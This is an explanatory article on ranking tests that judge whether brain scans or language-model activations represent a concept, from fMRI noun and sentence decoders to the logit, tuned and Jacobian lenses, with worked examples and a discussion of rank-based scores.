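# Ranking tests for whether a model's internal state represents a concept

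## What a ranking test is and what it is asked to show

A ranking test is a method for finding out whether the activity of a brain or an AI model at a given moment represents a particular concept. The researcher records the activity, uses a decoder to turn it into an estimate of meaning, and compares the estimate with every entry in a list of candidate concepts. The researcher then sorts the candidates from best match to worst, and the result is the position of the correct concept. First place is best, and guessing would put the correct concept near the middle on average.

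Neuroscientists were applying the test to brain scans by 2009. That year, *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, ranked words that were absent from its decoder's training data. Researchers now produce similar rankings from the activations of language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, interprets the top-ranked words as naming the concepts the model is reasoning with. That is a large conclusion to draw from a word's rank, which depends on the researchers' choice of decoder and word list as well as on the activity. Researchers also choose the statistic that combines many ranks into one number and the chance level that number is compared with.

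### Internal states

The internal state is the activity read out at one moment. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the scanner measures blood oxygenation, which changes with neural activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Collas, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026), in *Cephalonauts One*, scanned three people while they listened to French podcasts. They recorded an image every 0.52 seconds, each with roughly 50,000 voxels measuring 3 mm on each side. The blood response lags behind neural activity, so they paired each stretch of speech with the image taken 2.5 seconds after it. The decoder receives each brain state as a list of roughly 50,000 numbers, each an indirect and noisy measurement. Because of this noise, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, had to show each word four to six times and combine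 the scans to get one image per word.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which its layers read from and write to one after another. Early on, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are its prediction of the next token. An internal state of the model is the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

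A model's internal state contains no scanner noise. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats this state, a vector, as generally determined by the preceding text, so running the model again on the same text adds no information. But a model with 60 layers has 6,000 such states when it reads a 100-token prompt, one per layer for each token, so researchers who make a claim about "the model's state" need to specify which one they mean.

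### Decoders

A decoder is a function that maps an internal state to a label, a score or a point in a semantic space. It is usually called a probe when the state comes from an artificial network. Pereira and colleagues built a decoder that maps a brain image to a point in a 300-dimensional semantic space. Each word's position in that space depends on which other words occur near it in large collections of text, so words with similar uses lie close together. For each dimension, they fitted a separate ridge regression, a weighted sum of voxel values with a penalty on large weights, using the 5,000 voxels most informative about the training words.

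Decoding through a semantic space makes it possible to test words that were not in the decoder's training data. A word needs a position in the space to become a candidate, and that position can be computed from text alone, without first scanning a person thinking about the word.

Other decoders, such as classifiers, can learn to output labels directly, but a classifier can only output labels it has learned. A lens turns a language model's intermediate activation into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations* estimates how a small change in the activation would alter the model's scores for present and later tokens, averages that effect over a thousand prompts, and uses the average to score every token in the model's vocabulary. It needs no labelled examples of the concept.

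"Decoder" and "probe" also have other meanings. In machine learning, "decoder" often means a part of a network, and in face recognition, a "probe" is the photograph someone wants to look up.

### A test with five candidates

Suppose the semantic space has only five dimensions, each the answer to a yes-or-no question about an animal. A person looks at the word "dog", the scanner records an image, and the decoder predicts a number between 0 (no) and 1 (yes) for each question. The questions below come from an example in Palatucci and colleagues, but the predicted values are invented.

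| | Furry | Has a tail | Breathes underwater | Carnivorous | Slow-moving | Distance from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder's prediction | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| rabbit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| cow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| shark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| snail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.46 |

Dog is the target, the correct concept for the state. The five animals are the candidate set, and the other four are the distractors. The distance between the prediction and a candidate is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on the five questions. For dog, that is the square root of 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.73. Only rabbit is closer, so dog ranks second. Dog ranks above three of the four distractors, so its rank accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75.

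The decoder did well on fur, tail, water and speed. It failed on diet, the only question in the table that has different answers for a dog and a rabbit.

Even in this small test, the result depends on the measure of closeness. Collas and colleagues rank candidates by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Dog then scores 0.93 and rabbit 0.91, so dog moves up to first place, although the state and the decoder are the same. Straight-line distance also depends on length, which puts dog at a disadvantage. The prediction is a short vector because most of its values fall well below 1, and dog's vector is longer than rabbit's because it has three yeses instead of two.

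### Rank and the scores built on it

The target's rank *r* is one plus the number of distractors that score better than it does. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, distinguish three rules for ties: an optimistic rank, which puts the target ahead of everything it ties with; a pessimistic rank, which puts it behind; and the average of the two. Under the optimistic rule, a broken system that gives every candidate the same score would put the target first every time.

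Rank accuracy is the share of distractors ranked below the target. If the target ranks *r*th among *N* candidates, its rank accuracy is (*N* − *r*)/(*N* − 1), which is 1 at the top of the list and 0 at the bottom. If the decoder is guessing, every rank is equally likely, so the average rank is (*N* + 1)/2 and the average rank accuracy is 0.5, whatever the length of the list. This constant chance level is much of the score's appeal, since it puts a list of 40 words and a list of 40,000 on one scale. With two candidates, rank accuracy reduces to ordinary accuracy.

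Some authors report relative rank instead, *r*/*N*, for which low values are good and chance is again about 0.5.

Pairwise accuracy is how often the target beats a single distractor in a two-way choice. In the toy test, dog beats cow, shark and snail but loses to rabbit, so the pairwise accuracy is three in four, the same as the rank accuracy. The two measures agree whenever the same decoder tests one state against every distractor in turn. For their pairwise test, Pereira and colleagues instead took two brain images and two words at a time and checked whether the decoder matched them correctly, which lets a clear image make up for a poor one. On the same images, they found an average pairwise accuracy of 0.77 and an average rank accuracy of 0.74.

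Top-*k* accuracy is the share of trials in which the target is among the *k* best-scoring candidates. The toy trial fails at top-1 and passes at top-2. Chance is *k*/*N*, so a top-*k* figure means little without the length of the list. Collas and colleagues had about 2,000 candidate stretches of podcast, so chance for the top ten was 0.5%. With the most training data, their decoders reached a top-ten accuracy of 22.3% to 27.3%, depending on the listener. Over the same trials, the median relative rank was 0.022 to 0.034, or about 44th to 68th in a list of 2,000. The correct stretch therefore typically ranked above more than 95% of the list, but it missed the top ten in about three-quarters of trials.

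### Two meanings of "open-set"

Reports of ranking tests sometimes call the test open-set, and the word covers two situations that have little to do with each other.

In held-out ranking, the target is in the candidate set but was not in the decoder's training data. Suppose the toy decoder learned from scans for rabbit, cow, shark and snail, but none for dog. The correct answer is still among the candidates, because dog has a row in the table. Palatucci and colleagues state this condition for their method, which can recognise a new class as long as the class has an entry in the table of semantic features.

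In an absent-target test, the correct answer may be missing from the candidate set. Face recognition researchers call such a test open-set. Their candidate set is a gallery of known people, and the person in the photograph may not be one of them. Phillips and colleagues say the question is whose face it is when the person is certain to be in the gallery, and whether the face is known at all when the person may not be.

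If we remove dog from the toy table and keep the same brain image, rabbit still comes first, at a distance of 0.58. Dog has no rank to report, and nothing in the ranking shows that the right answer is missing. The tester therefore needs a threshold, a distance beyond which the answer is "none of these". A threshold of 0.5 would correctly reject rabbit, while 0.6 would accept it, producing a false alarm. But the stricter threshold also rejects correct matches that are a little too far away. Phillips and colleagues therefore report both how often the system finds people who are in the gallery and how often it raises an alarm over people who are not. In the same field, *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links false arrests to searches for people who were not in the database, and notes that most academic work assumes the person searched for is always there.

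The term "open-vocabulary" adds to the confusion. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026), which decodes words from electrical activity at the scalp, uses it for a pool of 250 to 300 distinct words, in contrast with the fixed lists of typically 50 words in speech prostheses. The pool varies, but it always contains the true word.

### What a good rank is taken to show

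Someone who sees a high rank for "dog" and concludes that the brain or model "had dog in mind" may be making any of three increasingly strong claims.

The *information claim* is that the state carries some information about the target, so knowing the state improves the odds of naming the concept at least slightly. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) expresses this by saying that a representation encodes a variable when the mutual information between them exceeds some threshold above zero. Even a decoder that could only tell furry animals from the rest would support the information claim. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) concludes that when a decoder succeeds on fresh data, the brain region must contain information about whatever the decoder predicted.

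The *identification claim* is that the state distinguishes the target from similar concepts, such as dog from rabbit. *The neuroscience of advanced scientific concepts* makes this kind of claim about physics concepts, which it describes as "reliably identifiable from their neural signatures". Its classifier ranked 45 physics concepts from brain images with a mean rank accuracy of 0.78, which means the correct concept ranked between 10th and 11th on average.

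Some experiments measure the broad and the fine distinction separately. Pereira and colleagues ran their pairwise test on sentences at three levels of difficulty. In one experiment, accuracy averaged 0.81 for sentences on different topics (an accordion and a butterfly), 0.70 for different subjects within a topic (an accordion and a clarinet), and 0.68 for two sentences from the same passage about accordions. *Analogy-Related Information Can Be Accessed by Simple Addition and Subtraction* scores each prediction twice. For example, it predicts the brain pattern for "wrench" from the patterns for "mechanic", "chalk" and "teacher". It then ranks the real pattern for "wrench" among those of 42 words, and separately tests whether the prediction looks more like the pattern for a tool than for a person or a building.

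The *use claim* is that the brain or the model itself uses the information in what it does next. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) treats this claim as part of the meaning of "representing". Saying that content can be decoded from a brain region means that the information is present, while saying that the region represents the content adds that the information serves to inform downstream regions. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* says that a classifier uses a variable if intervening to change the variable's value changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs. Decoding alone does not show whether a variable is used, because a probe may pick up information that later layers cannot exploit (*Representation in large language models*, 2025).

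Anthropic makes the use claim about its model, Claude, saying that the patterns it finds with its lens "causally mediate" performance on certain tasks. To support this claim, the researchers did more than rank tokens. In one procedure, they measured how strongly a state pointed towards each of two tokens, swapped the two values, wrote the altered state back into the model and ran the remaining layers.

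## How fMRI studies rank a word the decoder has never seen

A researcher can rank a word in two ways when the decoder's training included no brain image for it. One is to predict the brain image that each candidate word would produce and see which prediction is most like the real image. The other is to predict a description of the word's meaning from the brain image and find the candidate whose description fits best. Two papers published in 2008 used the first method. Palatucci and colleagues used the second a year later, with the scans from one of those papers.

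### Predicting the brain image

In *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (2008), Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues scanned nine people as they viewed 60 concrete nouns, each paired with a picture. The nouns came from 12 categories, such as animals, tools and vegetables, with five in each. Every participant saw every noun six times, and the researchers averaged each participant's six scans of a noun into one image.

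Their model describes a noun by 25 numbers, based on how often it occurs near each of 25 verbs in a trillion-word collection of text. The verbs mostly name things people do or sense, such as "eat", "push" and "ride". "Celery" scores 0.84 for "eat" after scaling. The predicted activity at a voxel is a weighted sum of the noun's 25 numbers, *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*₂₅*f*₂₅, where the *f*s are the numbers and the *c*s are weights the model learns separately for each voxel. Since the *f*s come from text alone, the model can predict an image for any noun in the collection.

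In the main test, the researchers trained the model on 58 nouns, had it predict images for the remaining two, and checked whether it matched the predictions to the real images correctly. It did so for 77% of pairs on average, ranging from 68% to 85% across participants. When they removed from training every noun in the same categories as the two test nouns, accuracy fell to 70%. When both test nouns came from one category, such as celery and corn, accuracy was 62%. Much of the original 77% therefore came from telling categories apart.

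Mitchell and colleagues also ran a ranking test. They trained their model on 59 nouns, then used it to predict a brain image for the held-out noun and for each of 1,000 frequent words. They ranked these 1,001 candidates by how closely each predicted image resembled the real image for the held-out noun. The correct noun had a mean percentile rank of 0.72, which puts it around 280th, well above the middle of the list but far from first.

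Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, got far better results with photographs. Two of the authors served as subjects and looked at 1,750 natural photographs while the scanner recorded three early visual areas of the brain. For each voxel, the team modelled the part of the visual field, the orientations and the level of detail it responds to. They then showed 120 new photographs and predicted the activity for each one. For each measured response, they chose the photograph whose predicted activity correlated best with it. They chose correctly for 110 of the 120 photographs (92%) with one subject and 86 (72%) with the other, whereas guessing would get one right on average.

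Those figures come from averaging over 13 viewings of each image. With a single viewing, accuracy was 51% and 32%. The first subject's score fell surprisingly little with a longer list, from 92% with 100 candidates to 82% with 1,000.

Kay and colleagues also used the size of the list to test what their decoder relied on. They built a second model that kept only the location and size of each voxel's visual field and ignored orientation and detail. They estimated by extrapolation that the full model's accuracy would fall to 10% with a list of about 3 billion photographs, while the reduced model's would fall to 10% with about 130,000. Location and size alone therefore could not account for the full model's success.

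Kay and colleagues had about 30 times as many training items, and their model described visual patterns, which early visual areas are known to process, so the two papers don't show that pictures are inherently easier to decode than words. When Kay and colleagues' method picked the wrong photograph, it tended to be one that looked like the correct one. Palatucci and colleagues point out that the method can identify which picture someone is viewing without identifying what is in it.

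### From voxels to semantic features

Palatucci and colleagues used Mitchell and colleagues' scans, which cover nine people and 60 nouns, but reversed the direction of prediction. Their decoder predicts a description of the noun from the brain image, and they then look up that description in a table of candidates.

They first reduced each image from roughly 20,000 voxels to 500, keeping those whose pattern of responses across the nouns was most consistent from one presentation to the next. They assumed that inconsistent voxels are mostly noise.

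They then described each noun in two ways. The first has 5,000 numbers, recording how often the noun occurs near each of the 5,000 most frequent words in a large text collection. The second has 218 numbers, which are people's answers to questions such as "Is it man-made?" and "Can you hold it?" Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes).

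Ridge regression connects the voxels to the description:

*Ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

*X* holds the training images, with one row per noun and one column per voxel. *Y* holds the descriptions of the same nouns, with one column per semantic feature. *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. *Ŵ* is the resulting table of weights, with one row per voxel and one column per feature. With the 218 questions as features, it has 109,000 weights to learn from 58 or 59 images. Without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the training images perfectly, and most of them would be useless for a new image.

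For a new image *x*, the decoder computes *f̂* = *xŴ* to predict the answer to every question. It then runs a nearest-neighbour search and outputs the candidate whose true answers are closest to the predicted ones in straight-line distance.

Each column of *Ŵ* corresponds to a question, not a noun, and the regression learns it from all the training nouns together. For example, it can learn "Can you hold it?" from the difference between screwdrivers and celery, which you can hold, and trains and houses, which you can't. Given an fMRI image for "bear", a word it wasn't trained on, the decoder can still predict that the thing is an animal and that you can't hold it, then use those answers to find a row in the table. Palatucci and colleagues compare this to speech recognition, in which a system that has learned phonemes can recognise a word it has no recordings of.

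The regression cannot learn anything from a question that has the same answer for every training noun. The method also cannot distinguish between two candidates with identical answers, so its formal version assumes that every candidate has a unique set of answers.

### Choosing between two new words

In the first experiment, Palatucci and colleagues left out two nouns, trained the decoder on the other 58, and tested which of the two better fitted each held-out image. The 60 nouns form 1,770 pairs, and each pair gives two comparisons, so each participant contributed 3,540.

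The decoder chose correctly 80.9% of the time on average with the 218 human-rated features (individual participants ranged from 71.9% to 90.3%) and 69.7% with the 5,000 corpus features (56.2% to 79.6%).

The scans and the regression method were the same for both feature sets, so the 11-point gap between them comes from how each set describes the nouns. A low score can therefore mean that the semantic space leaves out information the brain image contains, and 69.7% does not measure how much the brain activity reveals.

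The 80.9% is not directly comparable with the 77% that Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2008, because Palatucci and colleagues used a harder test. They judged each image by itself, while the 2008 test matched two images to two nouns jointly.

With "bear" and "dog" both left out of training, the decoder predicted many of the answers the two share, such as being an animal, and some that separate them, such as whether people see one daily. For each word, the predicted answers were closest to those for the correct noun.

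### Finding one new word in a list

A decoder can score well on two-way choices and still rarely rank the correct word first in a long list. A formula in the theoretical part of the same paper shows why. If a share *R* of all words lies closer to the decoder's prediction than the correct word does, the probability that at least one of *n* randomly drawn distractors ranks above the correct word is 1 − (1 − *R*)ⁿ. When *R* is 1%, the decoder chooses the correct word in 99% of two-way choices, but it ranks a distractor first 45% of the time when there are 59 distractors, and almost always when there are 940.

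On this reasoning, a longer list should produce fewer exact hits. Palatucci and colleagues found the opposite.

The decoder was trained on 59 nouns and tested on the 60th, and this was repeated for each noun and each participant, giving 540 trials. When the candidates were the 60 nouns from the scanner, the decoder using human-rated features ranked the correct noun first in 12 trials, compared with nine expected from guessing. When the candidates were the held-out noun and 940 other familiar, concrete nouns, the correct noun came first in 26 trials with the human-rated features and in 22 with the corpus features, compared with fewer than one expected from guessing. The discussion of statistical tests below considers how much can be concluded from such small counts. The hits were spread unevenly across participants, and for some the decoder picked the correct noun from the 941 more than 10%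 of the time.

This happens because every distractor in the short list is a noun from the training data, and the decoder's predictions are biased towards those nouns. Palatucci and colleagues point this out, and consider it noteworthy that the held-out noun ever ranked first.

Some algebra shows where the bias comes from. We can rewrite the prediction for a new image as

*f̂* = *xX*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ + *λI*)⁻¹*Y*

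Everything to the left of *Y* multiplies out to a row of 59 weights, one for each training noun. The prediction is a mixture of the training nouns' descriptions in these proportions, and the weights depend on how the new image relates to each training image. If the image for "bear" resembles the one for "dog", then "dog" gets a large weight. The description of "bear" was not in *Y*, so it contributes nothing. To rank first, it has to be closer to the prediction than the description of any training noun in the mixture. This can happen, since a mixture of dog, cow and horse may be more like a bear than like any one of the three, but it is a hard condition to meet. The short list also contains the four other members of the target's category, which are likely to be among the nouns with the largest weights.

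The long list seems to have contained none of the training nouns. Palatucci and colleagues added the held-out noun to it each time, which would have been unnecessary if it were already there. The list's length also fits. *Feature Selection Methods for Zero-Shot Learning of Neural Activity* (Caceres, Roos and colleagues, 2017), which reused the 218 questions, reports that the answers cover 1,000 objects, including the 60 used in the scanner. Removing those 60 leaves 940, the length of the long list.

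If so, each of the 26 hits in the long list shows only that the prediction was closer to the correct noun than to 940 nouns the decoder had not trained on. The prediction may still have been closer to one or more of the 59 nouns the decoder did train on. If the researchers had added those 59 to the long list, they could have had at most 12 hits with the human-rated features, because the correct noun would have had to rank above all 59 to come first.

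Counting only exact hits is also a harsh way to score this decoder. On the long list, median rank accuracy with the human-rated features was above 90% for every participant, although the mean was typically about ten percentage points lower, for reasons explained in a later section.

Caceres and colleagues later used the same scans to compare five ways of selecting voxels. They held out one noun at a time and ranked it among all 60. The mean rank accuracies were usually within about 5% of each other. One method reached a score similar to the best with around 100 voxels instead of 500, and it drew them from different parts of the brain. A good rank is therefore weak evidence about where in the brain the information is, since quite different selections of voxels can produce it. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the comparison uses the best result over several penalty strengths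 and numbers of voxels.

### Training on single concepts and decoding sentences

Sixty concrete nouns cover very little of what a person can think about. They include no verbs and no abstract ideas such as "dedication". Pereira and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into choosing the words.

The researchers started with text-derived vectors for about 30,000 English words and divided them into 200 groups of related words with a clustering algorithm. They discarded 20 groups that were hard to interpret and picked one representative word by hand from each of the other 180. These words were 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 29 adjectives and adverbs, and one function word. Sixteen people saw each word in a sentence, with a picture, and surrounded by five related words. Most words have several meanings, and these three settings were meant to show which one was intended.

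In the first experiment, they trained the decoder on 170 concepts at a time and tested it on the ten left out. Its mean rank accuracy was 0.74, which places the correct concept about 47th among 180 candidates. As in the short list of Palatucci and colleagues, nearly all the incorrect candidates were training words.

In the second and third experiments, the researchers trained a decoder for each participant on all 180 concepts and applied it to scans of the same person reading sentences. Each sentence's target was the average of the vectors of its content words. Eight participants read 384 sentences in one experiment, and six read 243 in the other. The funding agency supplied the sentences for the last experiment, which took place after the researchers had handed over their decoder, so they could not have adjusted it to suit those sentences. Few studies in this literature have this safeguard.

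In the third experiment, pairwise accuracy for sentences on different topics was 0.85, close to the 0.81 in the second experiment. Rank accuracy was 0.76 among the 384 sentences and 0.79 among the 243, which means the correct sentence placed about 93rd and 52nd on average. Both accuracies are slightly higher than the 0.74 for single concepts. One reason may be that none of the competing sentences had been in the training data, but sentences differ from single words in too many other ways to be sure.

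Participants in the 2008 study saw a picture with each of the 60 nouns, so a decoder could have succeeded partly by picking up what the picture looked like. Pereira and colleagues showed their test sentences without pictures. Rank accuracy on the 384 sentences dropped from 0.76 to 0.62 when they restricted the decoder to the brain's visual network, and to 0.70 when they restricted it to the language network. Visual appearance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

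In a last test, the researchers dropped the list of sentences and ranked the whole vocabulary of about 30,000 words against each decoded vector. They scored each sentence by the rank accuracy of its highest-ranked word. The median score was 0.96 in both experiments, but chance is also high because the score takes the best of several ranks. With five words, guessing gives a median of 0.87, and the researchers' simulations of guessing gave 0.86 and 0.88 for their two sets of sentences. A rank accuracy of 0.96 also leaves about 1,200 words ahead of the best word in the sentence. More impressively, the best word reached the top 1% for 24% of the sentences in one experiment and 33% in the other.

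### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most recent fMRI studies that compare brains with language models do not rank candidates. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies from 2023 to 2025. In 22, the researchers predicted brain activity from a language model's activations, which is the direction Mitchell and colleagues took in 2008, and typically scored the prediction by its correlation with the measured activity. Ranking is still common in studies that aim to recover words or images from a brain recording.

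*Mind captioning* (2025), like the 2009 decoder, first uses a linear map from fMRI to semantic features. Its features come from a language model that has processed captions of short videos, and it then generates a written description of what the person saw. One can score such descriptions by checking whether they identify the right video from a list. According to a second-hand summary, Particle.news' *Mind-Captioning Study Turns fMRI Signals Into Coherent Text Descriptions*, the best participants reached nearly 40% accuracy among 100 options when they were only remembering a video.

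Other groups have switched from fMRI to faster or cheaper recordings. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of neural activity outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. *Magnetoencephalography (MEG) Based Non-Invasive Chinese Speech Decoding* (2025) reports top-1 and top-5 accuracy among 48 words. A network that used MEG alone ranked the correct word first 6.65% of the time, and the paper's own method raised this to about 9.9%. Because the task was classification over a fixed set of words, a high rank is no evidence that the decoder can handle a new word.

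Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) estimates blood oxygenation by shining light through the scalp. *Towards semantic reconstruction of individual words from fnirs using clip loss* (2026) compares several decoders on fNIRS data. On one dataset, ridge regression, the method used in the 2009 study, had a top-5 accuracy of 10%, equal to chance. The best decoder, a neural network trained with a contrastive loss, reached 15%. This loss is lower when a prediction is close to the correct word's vector and far from other words' vectors.

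The table lists these results alongside those of the podcast study by Collas and colleagues. The chance levels in the fNIRS paper imply that it used candidate lists of two lengths, 50 and six.

| Study | Recording | Candidates | Score | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magnetoencephalography (MEG) Based Non-Invasive Chinese Speech Decoding* | MEG | 48 words | Top-5 | 33.8% | 10.4% |
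| *Towards semantic reconstruction of individual words from fnirs using clip loss*, first dataset | fNIRS | 50 | Top-5 | 15% | 10% |
| The same paper, second dataset | fNIRS | 6 | Top-2 | 49% | 33% |
| *Mind captioning*, recalled videos, best participants (figure from Particle.news) | fMRI | 100 | Top-1 | nearly 40% | 1% |
| Collas and colleagues | fMRI | about 2,000 stretches of podcast | Top-10 | 22.3% to 27.3% | 0.5% |

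The highest percentage in the table, 49%, is one of the weakest results because it comes from a list of only six, with second place counted as a success. *HDND* (2026) decodes words and Chinese characters from non-invasive recordings. It reports top-10 accuracy for words among 250 candidates, where chance is 4%, and for whole sentences, but cautions that even these two figures are not on the same scale.

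*HDND* also analyzes words that were absent from training separately, since a single score can mix them with trained words. It calls this analysis "zero-shot". The decoder can rank the new words because it outputs a point in a semantic space, as the 2009 decoder did. In *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026), "zero-shot" instead means there are no labels for imagined speech. The method converts MEG recordings of a person imagining speech into the responses that listening would produce, and passes these to a decoder trained on listening.

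That decoder ranks the imagined words above chance. The words it decodes best overlap with those it decoded best from listening, and the paper presents this overlap as confirmation that the decoding is meaningful. The overlap is weaker support than it appears, because a decoder that ranked the same few words highly for every recording would also produce it.

The reverse problem, in which the recording carries information about a word but the word never ranks well, has occurred on a public benchmark. *LibriBrain100* (2026) provides a hundred hours of MEG from people listening to speech, with a standard test on 50 words, including "the", "is" and "do", and also reports top-10 accuracy against the full vocabulary. The baseline decoder for the 50-word test matches MEG features to word vectors and ranks the words by similarity. When *MEG2text* (2026) retrained this baseline, some words' scores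 helped to distinguish the moments when the word was spoken from other moments, but these words never entered the top ten because competing words scored higher.

*MEG2text* addresses the ranking problem by keeping the learned features and adding a classifier that learns to choose among the candidate words. But it loses the ability to name words outside the training list, which made the 2009 design attractive.

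## How concepts are ranked inside language models

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary each time it predicts the next token. The most common way to rank concepts inside a model is to apply this scoring step to an earlier layer and sort the results. Researchers then don't need a list of training words or an external semantic space, because the model's weights contain an entry for every token.

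### The logit lens

The simplest such method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist published in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix, *W*ᵤ, directly to an intermediate state *h*:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

Here "norm" is the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. As *J-Space* (2026) explains, the result is the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

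The logit lens works only if an intermediate layer stores a concept along the same direction as the final layer does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to line up with *W*ᵤ. The lens is therefore unreliable in early layers, and it fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

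A later method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. This corrects for the change in coordinates between layers, but a lens trained to predict the answer tends to rank the answer first, which makes it harder to find intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens also places a matrix between the state and the unembedding, but the matrix comes from measuring how small changes spread through the network.

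If we change the residual stream slightly at layer *ℓ* and token position *t*, the later layers pass the change on, and the final-layer vector shifts at position *t* and at later positions *t*′. For a small enough change, the shift is a linear function of the change, described by a matrix called the Jacobian, ∂*h*_final,*t*′/∂*h*_*ℓ*,*t*. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number in the final vector changes with the *j*th number in the layer-*ℓ* vector.

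The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because the later layers do different things with the same information in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues average it over prompts, over positions *t*, and over all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards:

*J*_*ℓ* = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′/∂*h*_*ℓ*,*t*]

Averaging keeps the effects that recur across contexts and dilutes those specific to one prompt. *Anthropic's J-Lens* describes the computation. Each backward pass through the network produces the matrix row for one number in the final vector, and does this for every earlier layer at once. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, although ten were enough to beat the two older lenses.

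The readout is then

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*_*ℓ* *h*))

and sorting the scores gives every token in the vocabulary a rank. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

An invented example with two tokens and a state of two numbers shows what the matrix does. At the final layer, "eight" lies along (1, 0) and "spider" along (0, 1). An earlier layer uses the opposite arrangement, so its state *h* = (3, 1) mostly represents "spider". The logit lens scores "eight" 3 and "spider" 1, which is the wrong order. If the averaged Jacobian *J* swaps the two numbers, *Jh* is (1, 3) and "spider" ranks first.

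A real Jacobian relabels coordinates and also includes the average effect of how later layers process the state. A high rank for a word means that the state tends to make the model produce that word, now or later in the text, which is not quite the same as the layer already representing it.

The J-lens is similar to the fMRI decoders. Each row of *W*ᵤ*J*_*ℓ* is a vector for one token, and the token's score depends on how strongly the state points along that vector. Sorting the scores is much like the nearest-neighbour search in the 2009 fMRI study, with one vector per candidate.

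Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) also connect the matrix itself to regression in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. A least-squares linear regression that predicts *y*, the average final-layer vector at the current and later positions, from the state *h* has the slope Cov(*y*, *h*)Cov(*h*)⁻¹. Using a result by the statistician Charles Stein, they show that the averaged Jacobian exactly equals this slope if the states follow a Gaussian distribution. The ridge regression in the 2009 decoder is a penalized version of the same calculation.

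Real states are not exactly Gaussian, and no linear map can fully reproduce a nonlinear network. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, an open model, both sources of error are smaller in layers closer to the output. This would explain why the J-lens, like the logit lens, gives mostly noise in early layers.

### Ranking the spider

One prompt Gurnee and colleagues used is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer it in two steps, a model must work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. The target is "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readout included "spider" at intermediate layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

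*J-Space* includes a layer-by-layer run of a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. With the J-lens, "Spiders" enters the top eight tokens at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, body parts such as "legs" and "claws" move to the top of the list. With the logit lens, the lower layers give ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

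The rank of "spider" in this model therefore depends on the lens, layer and token position, so anyone who reports a rank has to say which ones they used.

Changes in rank from layer to layer can also be informative. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and tracked the ranks of the two intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49. All three were missing from the top of the list for roughly the first third of the network, then rose together. Their ranks separated around layer 71, on a scale from 0 to 100 by depth. The number 21 reached first place, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. Many numbers might rank fairly well in the middle of a sum, so these three peaking in the order of the calculation is better evidence than any one of their ranks.

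### Comparing the lenses on unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts to compare the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens. Each prompt should lead the model to compute a known word that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. Each of these words is a single token, and the researchers looked for it at one chosen token position per prompt.

A target counts as recovered at *k* if the lens ranks it among the top *k* tokens in at least one layer. Pass@*k* is the share of targets recovered at *k*. The overall score is the area under the curve of pass@*k* against the logarithm of *k*, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the target first scores 1.

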